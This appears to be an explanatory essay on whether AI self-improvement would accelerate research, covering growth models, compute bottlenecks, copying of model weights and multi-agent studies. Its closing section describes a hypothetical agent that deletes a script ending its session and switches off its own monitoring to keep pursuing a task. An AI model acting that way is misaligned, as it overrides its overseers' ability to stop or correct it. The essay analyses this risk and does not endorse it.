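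Yudkowsky replies that a graph of world output refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems grow only linearly. Under linear growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, but world output doubled faster and faster until the 1970s. This defeats the claim as worded, but not the more modest claim that no such system has kept accelerating without more people, because the population grew throughout. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has advanced linearly in recent decades. He blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified AI, but he doesn't argue for this in the reply.

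They disagree most sharply about whether brains limit AI research at all. Chollet writes that brains "were never a significant bottleneck". Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might then be 50 times as fast. If thinking alternated with waiting for results, that speedup would require everything other than thinking to take up only about 2% of research time today. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to avoid some of the waiting by choosing smaller experiments. Neither man had data on how much this would help.

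Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything people had worked out about the game. It shows that a machine can sometimes surpass civilization's accumulated knowledge without learning from it. But Go has fixed rules, and the program got the result of each game almost at once, whereas an AI researcher may have to train a large model for months to learn whether an idea was good. AlphaGo Zero also didn't get better at designing Go programs, so its progress wasn't recursive in the relevant sense, and Yudkowsky doesn't present it as a self-improving AI.

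### When the inventor is what improves

The history of technology contains good evidence about the effects of adding researchers, money and equipment, but none about researchers whose brains improve from one year to the next. Similarly, a farmer who has grown wheat in the same soil through twenty wet and dry years can estimate how much the harvest depends on rain, but his records can't show what better soil would do. Engelbart's experience and the chip industry's therefore don't show that improving researchers' brains would make little difference.

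History is a better guide to the limits outside the inventor. Watt had his main idea years before he had the money and the accurate cylinder he needed to use it. A cleverer Watt might have designed an engine that tolerated a worse cylinder, but he would still have had to pay for the engine and build it. Chollet's bottlenecks are limits of this kind, and there is no reason to expect all of them to disappear when the inventor is a machine.

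Earlier tools also changed the human inventor somewhat. A person with writing, algebra and a computer can solve problems that nobody could have solved ten thousand years ago, even though the human brain is much the same. Chollet and Hanson are right to count this as an improvement in our ability to invent, and it accompanied large increases in economic growth. Yudkowsky answers that people have to relearn everything in each generation, whereas an AI could pass on what it knows by copying. The earlier feedback loops therefore make continued bottlenecks likely, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will speed up progress no more than earlier tools did.

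### Karpathy's autonomy slider

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a version of the continuity view based on how he expects companies to use AI. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, was at least a decade away (Fortune, 2025). He called AI "an extension of computing" and was tempted to reject the question of how to chart its progress, since nobody has a single chart for the progress of computing since the 1970s.

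Karpathy expects AI to take over work gradually, along an "autonomy slider", rather than replace workers suddenly. In a call centre, for example, AI might handle 80% of the work while people do the rest, each supervising perhaps five AI systems. He expects AI models themselves to improve in a similarly piecemeal way, through better data, chips, algorithms and low-level chip software. Each might get perhaps 20% better, with none dominating. If these gains multiply, however, together they would roughly double overall performance.

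Gradual automation can also have abrupt effects near its end. If AI does its share of a job almost instantly, the job goes ten times as fast when people still do 10% of the original work, and a hundred times as fast when they do 1%. When their share reaches zero, they no longer limit the speed. In the interview, Patel raised the related possibility that wages might rise until AI could do 99% of a job, because the last 1% would be holding up everything else, and then collapse when AI could do that too. Karpathy didn't think this was happening to radiologists, whose work he considers too messy to automate soon. But if it did happen in AI research, decades of steady automation could end in a sudden change of pace, so Karpathy may be right that automation is gradual but wrong about its outcome.

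### Small insights in bulk

Hanson's explanation of Engelbart's failure depends on small insights coming from a large community. In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, an open-source program that lets an AI agent look for such insights. According to VentureBeat, the agent receives the code for training a model and a fixed computing budget, typically five minutes on one chip. It changes the code to try a possible improvement, trains the model and checks how well the model predicts text. It keeps the change if the result is better and otherwise returns to the previous version. One agent completed 126 experiments in a night.

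Fortune (2026) reported that Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried autoresearch on a model that used company data. He said it ran 37 experiments overnight and improved performance by 19%, an average of about half a percent per experiment. These are the sort of small insights Hanson had in mind, and no community had to supply them. The evidence is thin, since it's one user's account of one night, and the first night of tuning probably finds the easiest gains.

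The method works for improvements that a computer can test quickly. Many of the insights Engelbart needed were about people, such as which commands they would bother to learn, and an agent can't discover those overnight by training a model. AI research has more goals that a computer can score, so Hanson's argument is weaker there than it was for office software. Chollet's argument is no weaker for AI research. At five minutes each, 126 experiments take ten and a half hours, so the training runs alone would have filled the night, and an agent that thought ten times faster would have completed few extra experiments.

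Autoresearch also doesn't improve the agent that does the research. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* calls it the beginning of language models training smaller language models on their own. The smaller model doesn't become the next researcher, so by Yudkowsky's standard the loop is still open. It would close if the same changes improved the large models that act as agents, but an improvement that works in a five-minute run may fail in a model thousands of times larger, and testing it there takes far more compute.

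Even a closed loop wouldn't necessarily let one group get far ahead of everyone else. Karpathy gave autoresearch away, so anyone with a suitable chip could use it. A community of researchers with AI agents will also find more small insights than a single laboratory with the same agents. A company that kept a much better research agent to itself would come closer to UberTool than Engelbart did, though it would probably still depend on the same chip factories as its rivals.

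## What does thinking faster change?

Karpathy's autoresearch agent needed a whole night to run 126 experiments because each training run took five minutes. People who expect AI to differ in kind from earlier feedback loops usually imagine a much faster process, and many start by comparing brain cells with transistors.

### Fast chips and fast thinkers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists speed first among the advantages a digital mind could have over a biological one. AI Impacts reprints the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs through about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second at best, and light is 2.5 million times as fast. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website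 If Anyone Builds It, estimates that a machine would be at least ten thousand times as fast as a brain even if it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural operation.

In a short story by Yudkowsky, people are the fast thinkers. Aliens outside our universe send them one picture every ten years, and scientists spend each decade working out everything they can from the latest one. Eventually people trick the aliens into helping them build machines in the aliens' world. People have had half a billion years to plan an encounter that lasts three days for the aliens.

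That makes the people in the story about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. AI models have no such advantage over their makers, and a chip's clock speed is a poor guide to how fast a model thinks. The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* adds up the delays inside an AI chip. One tick of the clock takes about a billionth of a second. But the basic operation of a neural network, multiplying two grids of numbers, takes about 100 millionths of a second if the grids are big enough to use the chip efficiently. A large language model might do 200 of these multiplications in a row, each using the result of the one before, so it takes about 20 thousandths of a second to produce one token (a word or part of a word).

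At 50 tokens a second, the model writes about 20 words in the time a fast typist writes one. The chip can serve many requests in the 20 milliseconds it takes to produce each token, so it can run many AI workers at once, but this doesn't make any of them think faster.

Hardware has improved since the post was written, when the H100 was Nvidia's newest AI chip. But even a model that wrote twenty times as fast would be only about 400 times as fast as the typist. One commenter argues that engineers could make a model a million times as fast as the brain by giving each of its 175 billion connections its own circuit. The commenter estimates that this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, and companies earn more from slower chips that many users share. Another participant calls the idea speculative. If it works, today's speeds depend on what customers will pay for as well as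 on physics.

Writing quickly also doesn't guarantee finishing a task quickly. A participant in the same discussion points out that in 1997, a chess program on an ordinary computer could match the best human players only if it had far more time to think than they did. An AI agent that does research may write a program in a minute and then wait a day for it to run. METR's time horizon, a popular measure of what agents can do, is the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It doesn't measure how long the model takes. An agent with a horizon of ten hours might finish a task that would take a person ten hours in twenty minutes or in two days.

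### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers who run on those computers do all the work behind each doubling. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, are complete about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and infinitely many more would have to fit into the time left.

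This is how *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells a model from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's own version worked through the number of AI researchers, not their speed. He assumed that human computer scientists double the computing power a dollar buys every four years. Somebody then spends a fixed sum each year on AI computer scientists, and gets more of them for the money as computers become cheaper. Once there are as many AI computer scientists as human ones, the next doubling takes only two years. He wrote this as two equations:

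dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly budget, and the constant A, about 0.173, makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. If the budget could initially buy a tenth of a human-sized community each year, c reaches infinity after about 11 years. This takes less than five years with ten times the budget and more than 21 with a tenth of it.

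Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped applying, so he didn't take this one literally. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, which he thought would be enough to give society a century's worth of inventions in one year.

When people do the research, better computers don't speed it up much, though both versions assume that they speed it up directly. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considers what would happen if Intel's engineers had much older or much newer computers on their desks. He guesses that chips would double in power every 19 months with the older computers and every 17 with the newer ones, instead of every 18, because computing power isn't what holds the engineers back. Solomonoff's loop is stronger because his researchers run on the computers they improve, but they would still have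 to wait for a factory to make each new chip.

### Rounds with a minimum length

Suppose no round can take less than three months, roughly the time a factory needs to produce the first chips of a new design. The table shows how fast computers would become relative to their starting speed.

| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum round | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
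| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

From the fourth round on, speed doubles every three months and so rises sixteenfold each year, compared with about 41% a year at the start. This is very fast, but it is still exponential growth, so speed remains finite at every date.

Ord has a theorem that covers all loops of this kind. Capability reaches infinity in a finite time if, and only if, two things are true:

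- **The lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total**, as 2 + 1 + ½ + … does. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
- **The gains from the rounds add up to an infinite total.** This is easier to satisfy than it sounds, since even gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on eventually pass any number.

A loop that fails one condition can't make up for it by far exceeding the other. In Ord's first example, the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each round multiplies capability, A, by 2 to the power of A. In the second, the rounds shorten very slightly faster (round n lasts 1/n^1.01 of a year), and each adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second loop reaches infinite capability in a finite time.

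Anyone living through these loops would care much more about the first. If both start with a capability of 1, four rounds take a little over two years. By then the first loop's capability is a number with more than 600 digits, while the second's is about 3.1. The second does reach infinity, but only after about a hundred years. Ord's theorem settles whether a mathematical infinity is possible, but not whether people should worry.

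He also warns against judging by doubling times. If each round brings a bigger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero even though every round takes three months and growth never becomes infinite in a finite time. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training phase and later training on tasks with checkable answers.

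If each generation takes some minimum time, an intelligence explosion would have several phases. At first, progress is exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, it levels off near some limit, which might come from the available training data, the chips, the type of algorithm, or intelligence itself. In the table, the growth rate climbs for the first three and a half years and is constant afterwards.

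Ord finds this pattern plausible, but it requires each round to bring a similar percentage gain. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear. If the difficulty of finding ideas rose quickly enough, progress might level off before the rounds had become much shorter.

Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar speed limit with a continuous model. In the model, an improvement in AI starts to help with research only after a delay, once a company has built it into a finished successor. A reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use, compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how much harder later research becomes. If the number is 1.5, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most half in each development cycle. With a three-month cycle, the limit is about fivefold a year, and faster research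 can't raise this limit unless the cycle gets shorter.

Faster research doesn't change the reproduction number in Burtsev's basic model either, because both the gains and the difficulties arrive sooner. So in that model, faster thinking alone wouldn't help a loop pass the acceleration test.

### Waiting for training runs

The benefit of faster thinking depends on how much of each research cycle consists of thinking. Suppose a cycle of AI research takes 100 days. Researchers spend 60 of them choosing ideas, writing code and interpreting results, and 40 waiting for training runs. If AI does the researchers' work 100 times as fast, that work takes 0.6 days. The training runs still take 40, so the whole cycle takes 40.6 days and is only about 2.5 times as fast as before. Thinking a million times as fast would hardly shorten the cycle further, because the training runs would still take 40 days.

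If thinking takes up a share p of the cycle and becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times as fast. When s is very large, this is close to 1 ÷ (1 − p), so the share of time spent waiting limits the speedup.

This imaginary laboratory would run only 2.5 times as fast, but under the pace test it would already count as a break with the past, as long as nobody had to stop and review the results.

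The example is too pessimistic in suggesting that AI researchers would sit idle for 40 days, since they could work on other projects while they wait. But those projects also need chips for experiments, and a laboratory whose researchers thought 100 times as fast would soon have far more ideas than it could test. The question then becomes how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute.

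### Can labour replace compute?

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer this with data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They treat AI research as the output of two inputs, labour and research compute, and estimate the elasticity of substitution between them, written σ (sigma). σ is the percentage by which companies raise their compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, meaning a company can get around a shortage of one by using more of the other, and complements if σ is below 1. If σ is zero, extra researchers without extra compute achieve nothing, like extra bakers who have to share one full oven.

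Whether an intelligence explosion can happen on a fixed stock of chips depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, AI labour can keep adding to research, and progress accelerates as long as the added labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute caps research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how fast they think. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. But if that were so, a fixed team of people would already be making accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

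Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They combined estimates of staff numbers, wages, training compute and the rental price of chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and companies used much more of it per employee. In the basic version of the model, these data give a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes.

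The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. An idea for improving the best models may need a test on a model of nearly the same size, and the best models keep getting bigger. The price of each such test therefore rose faster than wages, even as computing got cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and large experiments are perfect complements.

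The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of large experiments. The second version seems closer to how companies decide whether to trust a new method, but its data are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant across all companies and years, although they want to measure its effect. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

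The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculate compute prices in another way, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 under which the two inputs are complements. The data also come from human researchers before AI did much of the work, so they include nothing like a sudden hundredfold increase in the speed of thought.

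Later work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) acknowledges that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress, but leaves this out of its model. Cunningham and colleagues list the compute needed to run AI systems that do research as another possible bottleneck, separate from the compute for experiments and for training. If a laboratory speeds up these systems by giving them more chips, it has fewer left for testing their ideas.

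### Better and smaller experiments

Those who expect a large speed-up reply that the 40 days of waiting aren't fixed. A researcher with a hundred times as long to think about each experiment could find bugs before starting it, stop hopeless runs early and avoid tests whose results are predictable. If this cut the waiting to 4 days, the cycle would take 4.6 days, making it almost 22 times as fast as the original. Most of that gain comes from needing less compute, so the reply depends on how much compute the extra thinking can save.

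Yudkowsky's story about the aliens is mainly an argument for this view. In it, people work out the physics of the aliens' universe so well that the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expected. He thinks human scientists learn only a tiny part of what their observations could teach them. He may well be right, but the pictures in his story follow exact and fairly simple laws. AI researchers have no comparable laws for calculating whether a new training method will still work in a model a thousand times larger. Whitfill and Wu mention that an algorithm that suits a small model such as GPT-2 might be bad for a larger one such as GPT-4.

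The second version of the model includes small experiments. If researchers can learn the same thing from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many. But human researchers already rely on small runs, so these would ease the compute bottleneck only if AI became better than people at predicting large results from small ones. AI would have to keep getting better at this for research to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

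The reply is strongest for work like speeding up existing code, where a short test is conclusive, and weakest for methods whose benefits appear only in very large models. Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of how much progress comes from each kind of work. Randomised trials would be better evidence than company accounts, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run some.

### Software, chips and factories

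AI might improve chip technology and chip production as well as software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the three resulting feedback loops, of which the software loop is the fastest. The last column gives rough estimates of how much each loop could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with how efficiently the software uses it.

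| Loop | Work AI would take over | Time for one round | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a leading model, less for later adjustments | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research on chips and on the machines and processes that make them | Many months | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, with robots | Years | A hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

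Faster thinking helps most with software, where thinking makes up more of the work and a new version needs no new factory. At a building site, workers or robots have to move materials and install machines, so a faster planner can only reduce the time they waste.

Forethought thinks the slower loops are more likely to accelerate once AI runs them. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, it puts the chance at about 50% for software alone (potentially the fastest loop), 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. It reasons that in production, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, whereas software researchers may run out of good ideas.

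Forethought suggests that the theoretical maximum speed of progress is about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling every day or so instead of every three months. That is hard to reconcile with three-month training runs. If effective compute doubled every day, it would double about 90 times during a single run, but Forethought thinks software can improve only a trillionfold in total, which is 40 doublings. Progress at that speed would have to come from changes that need no full training run, or from much shorter runs.

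If better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, a company could train an equally good model in nine days instead of three months, which would shorten the generation time. Or it could spend the full three months training a better model, which would increase the gain per round.

In one of the scenarios Forethought finds plausible, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, and then the improvement slows. Further progress depends on new chips and factories, and is fairly slow again at first but eventually becomes extremely fast.

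## What does copying workers and their knowledge change?

An AI company that can't make a model much faster can still run more copies of it. A trained model is a file, so it is as easy to copy as any other file. "Copying" can refer to running more instances of a model, merging what they learn into one model, or passing messages between them. These methods differ in how they work and what they cost.

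### Instances, merged weights and messages

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the artificial neurons in its network affect one another. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which a fast data-centre link carries in about 40 seconds. Instances of the model running on the same chips can share one set of weights, and each needs only some extra memory for the text it is working on. Running more instances mainly takes more computing power, because each one uses chips for as long as it works. Each instance starts with everything the model learned in training, but lacks the information that other instances gather afterwards.

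During training, copies of a model merge what they learn. A company gives each copy a different batch of data. Each copy calculates how it would change every weight to improve its predictions on that batch, and then all of them adopt the average change. Suppose one weight is 0.50. If a copy reading chemistry papers would raise it by 0.04 and a copy reading legal judgments would lower it by 0.02, the average change is an increase of 0.01, so both set it to 0.51. The copies stay identical, and each has learned something from both batches.

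This averaging takes a lot of network traffic, although in 2023 Google DeepMind found a method that let eight groups of chips communicate about 500 times less without making the model worse. Averaging also works only if the copies began with the same weights and haven't drifted far apart. Two networks trained separately may use different neurons for the same purpose, so their average usually performs much worse than either one.

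Agents can also exchange messages and files, as people do, without changing their weights. If each agent writes a report and reads everyone else's, ten agents must do 90 readings and a hundred must do 9,900. A manager who summarises the reports reduces the reading but loses detail. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and what it reads today won't help with tomorrow's task unless it gets the text again.

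### How many instances could one cluster run?

Suppose a company stops using a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for training and uses it to run a finished model. Producing a token takes about two calculations for each weight used, so a model that uses 200 billion weights per token needs about 400 billion calculations. Each chip can do about a thousand trillion calculations a second, but it spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so assume it achieves 10% of that rate. The cluster then produces 25 million tokens a second, enough for 500,000 instances that each write 50 tokens a second. A company with 4,000 researchers would have 125 instances per researcher, working day and night.

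This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The same chips could run only 50,000 instances of a model that used 2 trillion weights per token. Agents also use a lot of computing for reading, and the company would need some of the chips for experiments. On the other hand, 100,000 H100s is a small cluster by the standards of 2026. In any case, half a million instances couldn't do the work of half a million researchers if the model can't do some essential part of the job.

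### Hinton on sharing knowledge

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks AI models have a great advantage over people because their copies can pool what they learn. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) attributes this to the separation of software from hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing, but any of them can run exactly the same model. When a system's knowledge depends on the quirks of its own hardware, as a brain's does, that knowledge can't be copied directly to another system. A younger system has to learn by imitating the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls a "slow and painful" kind of education.

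At a 2024 conference, Hinton asked his audience to imagine that each of them took a course in a different subject. If they could then average the changes in their brains, each of them would know what all of them had learned (Buntz, 2024, *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*).

Hinton also estimated, in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits. The data-centre link would carry that in 2.5 seconds. Linguists estimate that speech conveys about 39 bits a second, so saying a trillion bits aloud would take about 800 years. Most of those bits may be unnecessary. In 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues found that they could leave out 99.9% of the exchange when training the networks of the time. But saying the remaining 0.1% aloud would still take about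 ten months, ten million times as long as the link would take to send the full trillion bits.

Hinton claimed in the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* that digital models are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. But a bit of information in speech can be far more useful than a bit in a weight change, because the listener already knows so much. For example, a colleague can save a researcher a month of work with one sentence by mentioning that a dataset is full of duplicates.

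Forethought estimates that if the first AI as good as top human experts takes 10^29 calculations to train, it will learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. Copying can make up for this, because a company has to train the AI only once. If the company runs 100,000 copies, the training calculations per copy are about as many as a person needs to learn.

Training a scientist takes more than twenty years and has to be repeated for every new scientist. Printing made it cheap to copy what scientists had written, and the internet made it almost free to deliver, but readers still had to spend years learning to understand it. Copying an AI model's weights reproduces both what the model has already learned and its ability to use it, so the copy doesn't have to repeat that training.

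Some knowledge is never written down. As Forethought points out, research on chips often relies on specialised skills that pass from master to apprentice outside AI companies. Someone would have to record those skills in a form a model could learn from before anyone could copy them.

### Bostrom's list

Hinton's argument covers only part of Bostrom's list of digital advantages. On the hardware side, Bostrom adds more computing elements, more storage and longer-lasting parts to the advantages in speed. His software advantages begin with editability, since it is easier to try changes on a program than on a brain. New modules and algorithms could also give a digital mind abilities that no brain has. The other three concern copying:

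- **Duplicability.** A company can copy a program until it fills the available hardware. People reproduce slowly, and their children start out helpless.
- **Goal coordination.** Copies that shared an aim could avoid many of the conflicts of interest that hamper human organisations.
- **Memory sharing.** A billion copies might synchronise every hour, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour.

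Bostrom notes that AI systems need a common format to share memories, so two arbitrary systems couldn't simply swap them. Identical weights also don't guarantee that copies will work toward the same goal. If one instance is told to finish a program quickly and another to find its faults, they may get in each other's way, as two employees might.

### How instant is the sharing?

MIT Sloan quotes Hinton as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." This is a fair description of training, but it doesn't apply to most models people use, because their weights stay the same from one task to the next.

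The Korean-language OhmyNews opinion piece *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") argues that Hinton's wording misleads the public. A chatbot that seems to remember an earlier conversation is rereading saved text. It also objects that copies on different servers may compute opposite changes to the same weight, and that the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware.

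The last two objections are weak. Averaging is meant to combine conflicting changes, as with the chemistry and law copies, although some of what each copy learned cancels out. Small differences in calculation hardly matter if every copy can load the same new weights afterwards.

The delay in passing on what one instance learns is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent spends a day discovering that a software bug is ruining a certain kind of training run. The other instances still don't know about the bug that evening. The agent can leave a note, which another instance can read in seconds, but only if it knows to look. To put the lesson into the model's weights, the company has to collect records of the work, remove errors, train the model on the rest, check that it hasn't lost other abilities and replace the old version. This might take days for a small adjustment, or about three months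 if the company waits for its next leading model.

AI workers share new discoveries much as people do, by writing and reading, only faster. Copying has a larger advantage for established skills, because a company can add a thousand AI experts in last year's methods within minutes.

Copies also have the same blind spots. If three reviewers each miss 20% of bugs and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of bugs will be missed by all three. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and the 20% are bugs that the model can't recognise, all three will miss them. Varying the instructions and adding randomness to the output help, but they can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Even using models from different companies may not solve this. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one large set of test questions, they chose the same wrong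 answer 60% of the time.

### Do many agents outperform one?

The simplest way to use more instances is to give them all the same problem. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues did this with real programming problems and a DeepSeek language model. One attempt per problem solved 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 56%, so 250 times as many attempts solved about 3.5 times as many problems. This gain depended on automatic tests to identify a correct answer. On tasks without such tests, methods such as taking a majority vote stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

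Dividing the work among agents can help more. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90.2% better than a single agent on its internal research test, which mostly involved searching for information. The group of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so some of the improvement came from using nearly four times as much computing. Anthropic added that most programming tasks have fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does.

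In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT published a fairer comparison, in which single agents and teams had similar amounts of computing. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents. On financial analysis, where agents could study different questions separately, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Messages between agents used up computing that a single agent could have used on the problem.

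These results come from 2024 and 2025 models. Newer ones may coordinate better, since OpenAI's agents organised themselves through a shared message board during the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. But extra agents should still help more with parallel work than with sequential work, and AI research involves both. A thousand agents can test a thousand settings for a training run, but they would be much less useful for working out why one run failed if each clue depends on the last.

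### From more copies to faster growth

In Jones's equation, Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), the number of researchers, L, comes from outside the loop. Suppose that AI systems can do all the research as well as people, and let A stand for the efficiency of their algorithms. If an improvement halves the computing that a researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore replaces the number of researchers with compute, C, times efficiency:

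L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

Ȧ = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). With fixed compute, this rate rises as algorithms improve if λ is greater than β, and falls if β is greater. Growth therefore speeds up only if the gain from extra researchers, after allowing for duplicated work, outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

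If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2). If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling lowers it by about 13%. The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took a year.

| λ | β | Fixed number of human researchers | AI researchers on a fixed number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 47 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 years | 10 years |
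| 0.4 | 0.6 | 122 years | 20 years |

Copying makes a large difference in all three rows, but only the first passes the acceleration test. Even in the last row, where growth keeps slowing, ten doublings take a sixth as long as with a fixed human staff.

Copying adds a second feedback loop. Existing technology already affects the search for new ideas, with an elasticity of 1 − β. With copying, better algorithms also supply more researchers, with an elasticity of λ. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the elasticities of separate paths add up, so the total is 1 + λ − β.

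In Kremer's population loop, better technology led to more thinkers until birth rates fell. Copying AI researchers also restores that link, and the new researchers need no time to grow up.

Ord points out that the derivation describes a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on increasing its intelligence. But it is a lower bound only if nothing else holds the researchers back. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI agents may lack "taste", the judgement to choose promising projects. If people still have to choose the projects, running more agents will bring diminishing gains.

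The equation also assumes that every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026. But a model that takes less computing to train doesn't necessarily take less to run. If each doubling of training efficiency allowed only 50% more instances, then with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the growth rate would fall by about 3% per doubling instead of rising by 15%.

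The value of λ for AI researchers is also unclear. Ord considers the optimistic possibility that each researcher becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another's work. If each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, growth would be faster than exponential but would never become infinite. He thinks duplicated effort could easily cancel this benefit.

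Copies may duplicate more work than people do, because they tend to have the same ideas. If research worked like Brown's repeated attempts, λ would be about 0.23, though the agents in those attempts didn't divide the work. A company could get a wider range of ideas by training several models separately, but it would have to pay for each training run, and it couldn't combine what the models learned by averaging their weights.

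## What changes if the system pursues its own goals?

More copies of AI systems and faster chips would speed up AI research, but people could still decide what the research was for. They might lose that power if the AI systems doing the research pursued goals of their own, because the systems would then have a reason to work around any correction that interfered with those goals.

No steam engine could resist its operator's attempts to stop or change it. The nearest thing was the governor that Boulton and Watt began fitting in 1788, a pair of heavy balls that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve again. This counteracts some disturbances, such as a heavier load, but the governor can move only that one valve. If the operator puts out the fire under the boiler, the valve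 opens wide and the engine stops anyway. A compiler doesn't resist changes at all, so an engineer who changes its code has a different compiler the next time it runs.

A system can resist correction only if it can predict what the correction would do, has some way to prevent it, and selects its actions by their results. An AI agent that can edit files on the computer it uses may meet all three conditions. Suppose it has to speed up a slow program and finds a script that will end its session in an hour. If it takes whatever actions make success most likely, it may delete the script to get more time.

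Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program searches only through board positions. Its goal has no meaning outside them, so more computing power won't lead it to protect its own power supply. This is true of chess programs, but an agent that can type any command into a computer has many more options, which can include switching off its own monitoring.

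### Three things people mean by "its own goals"

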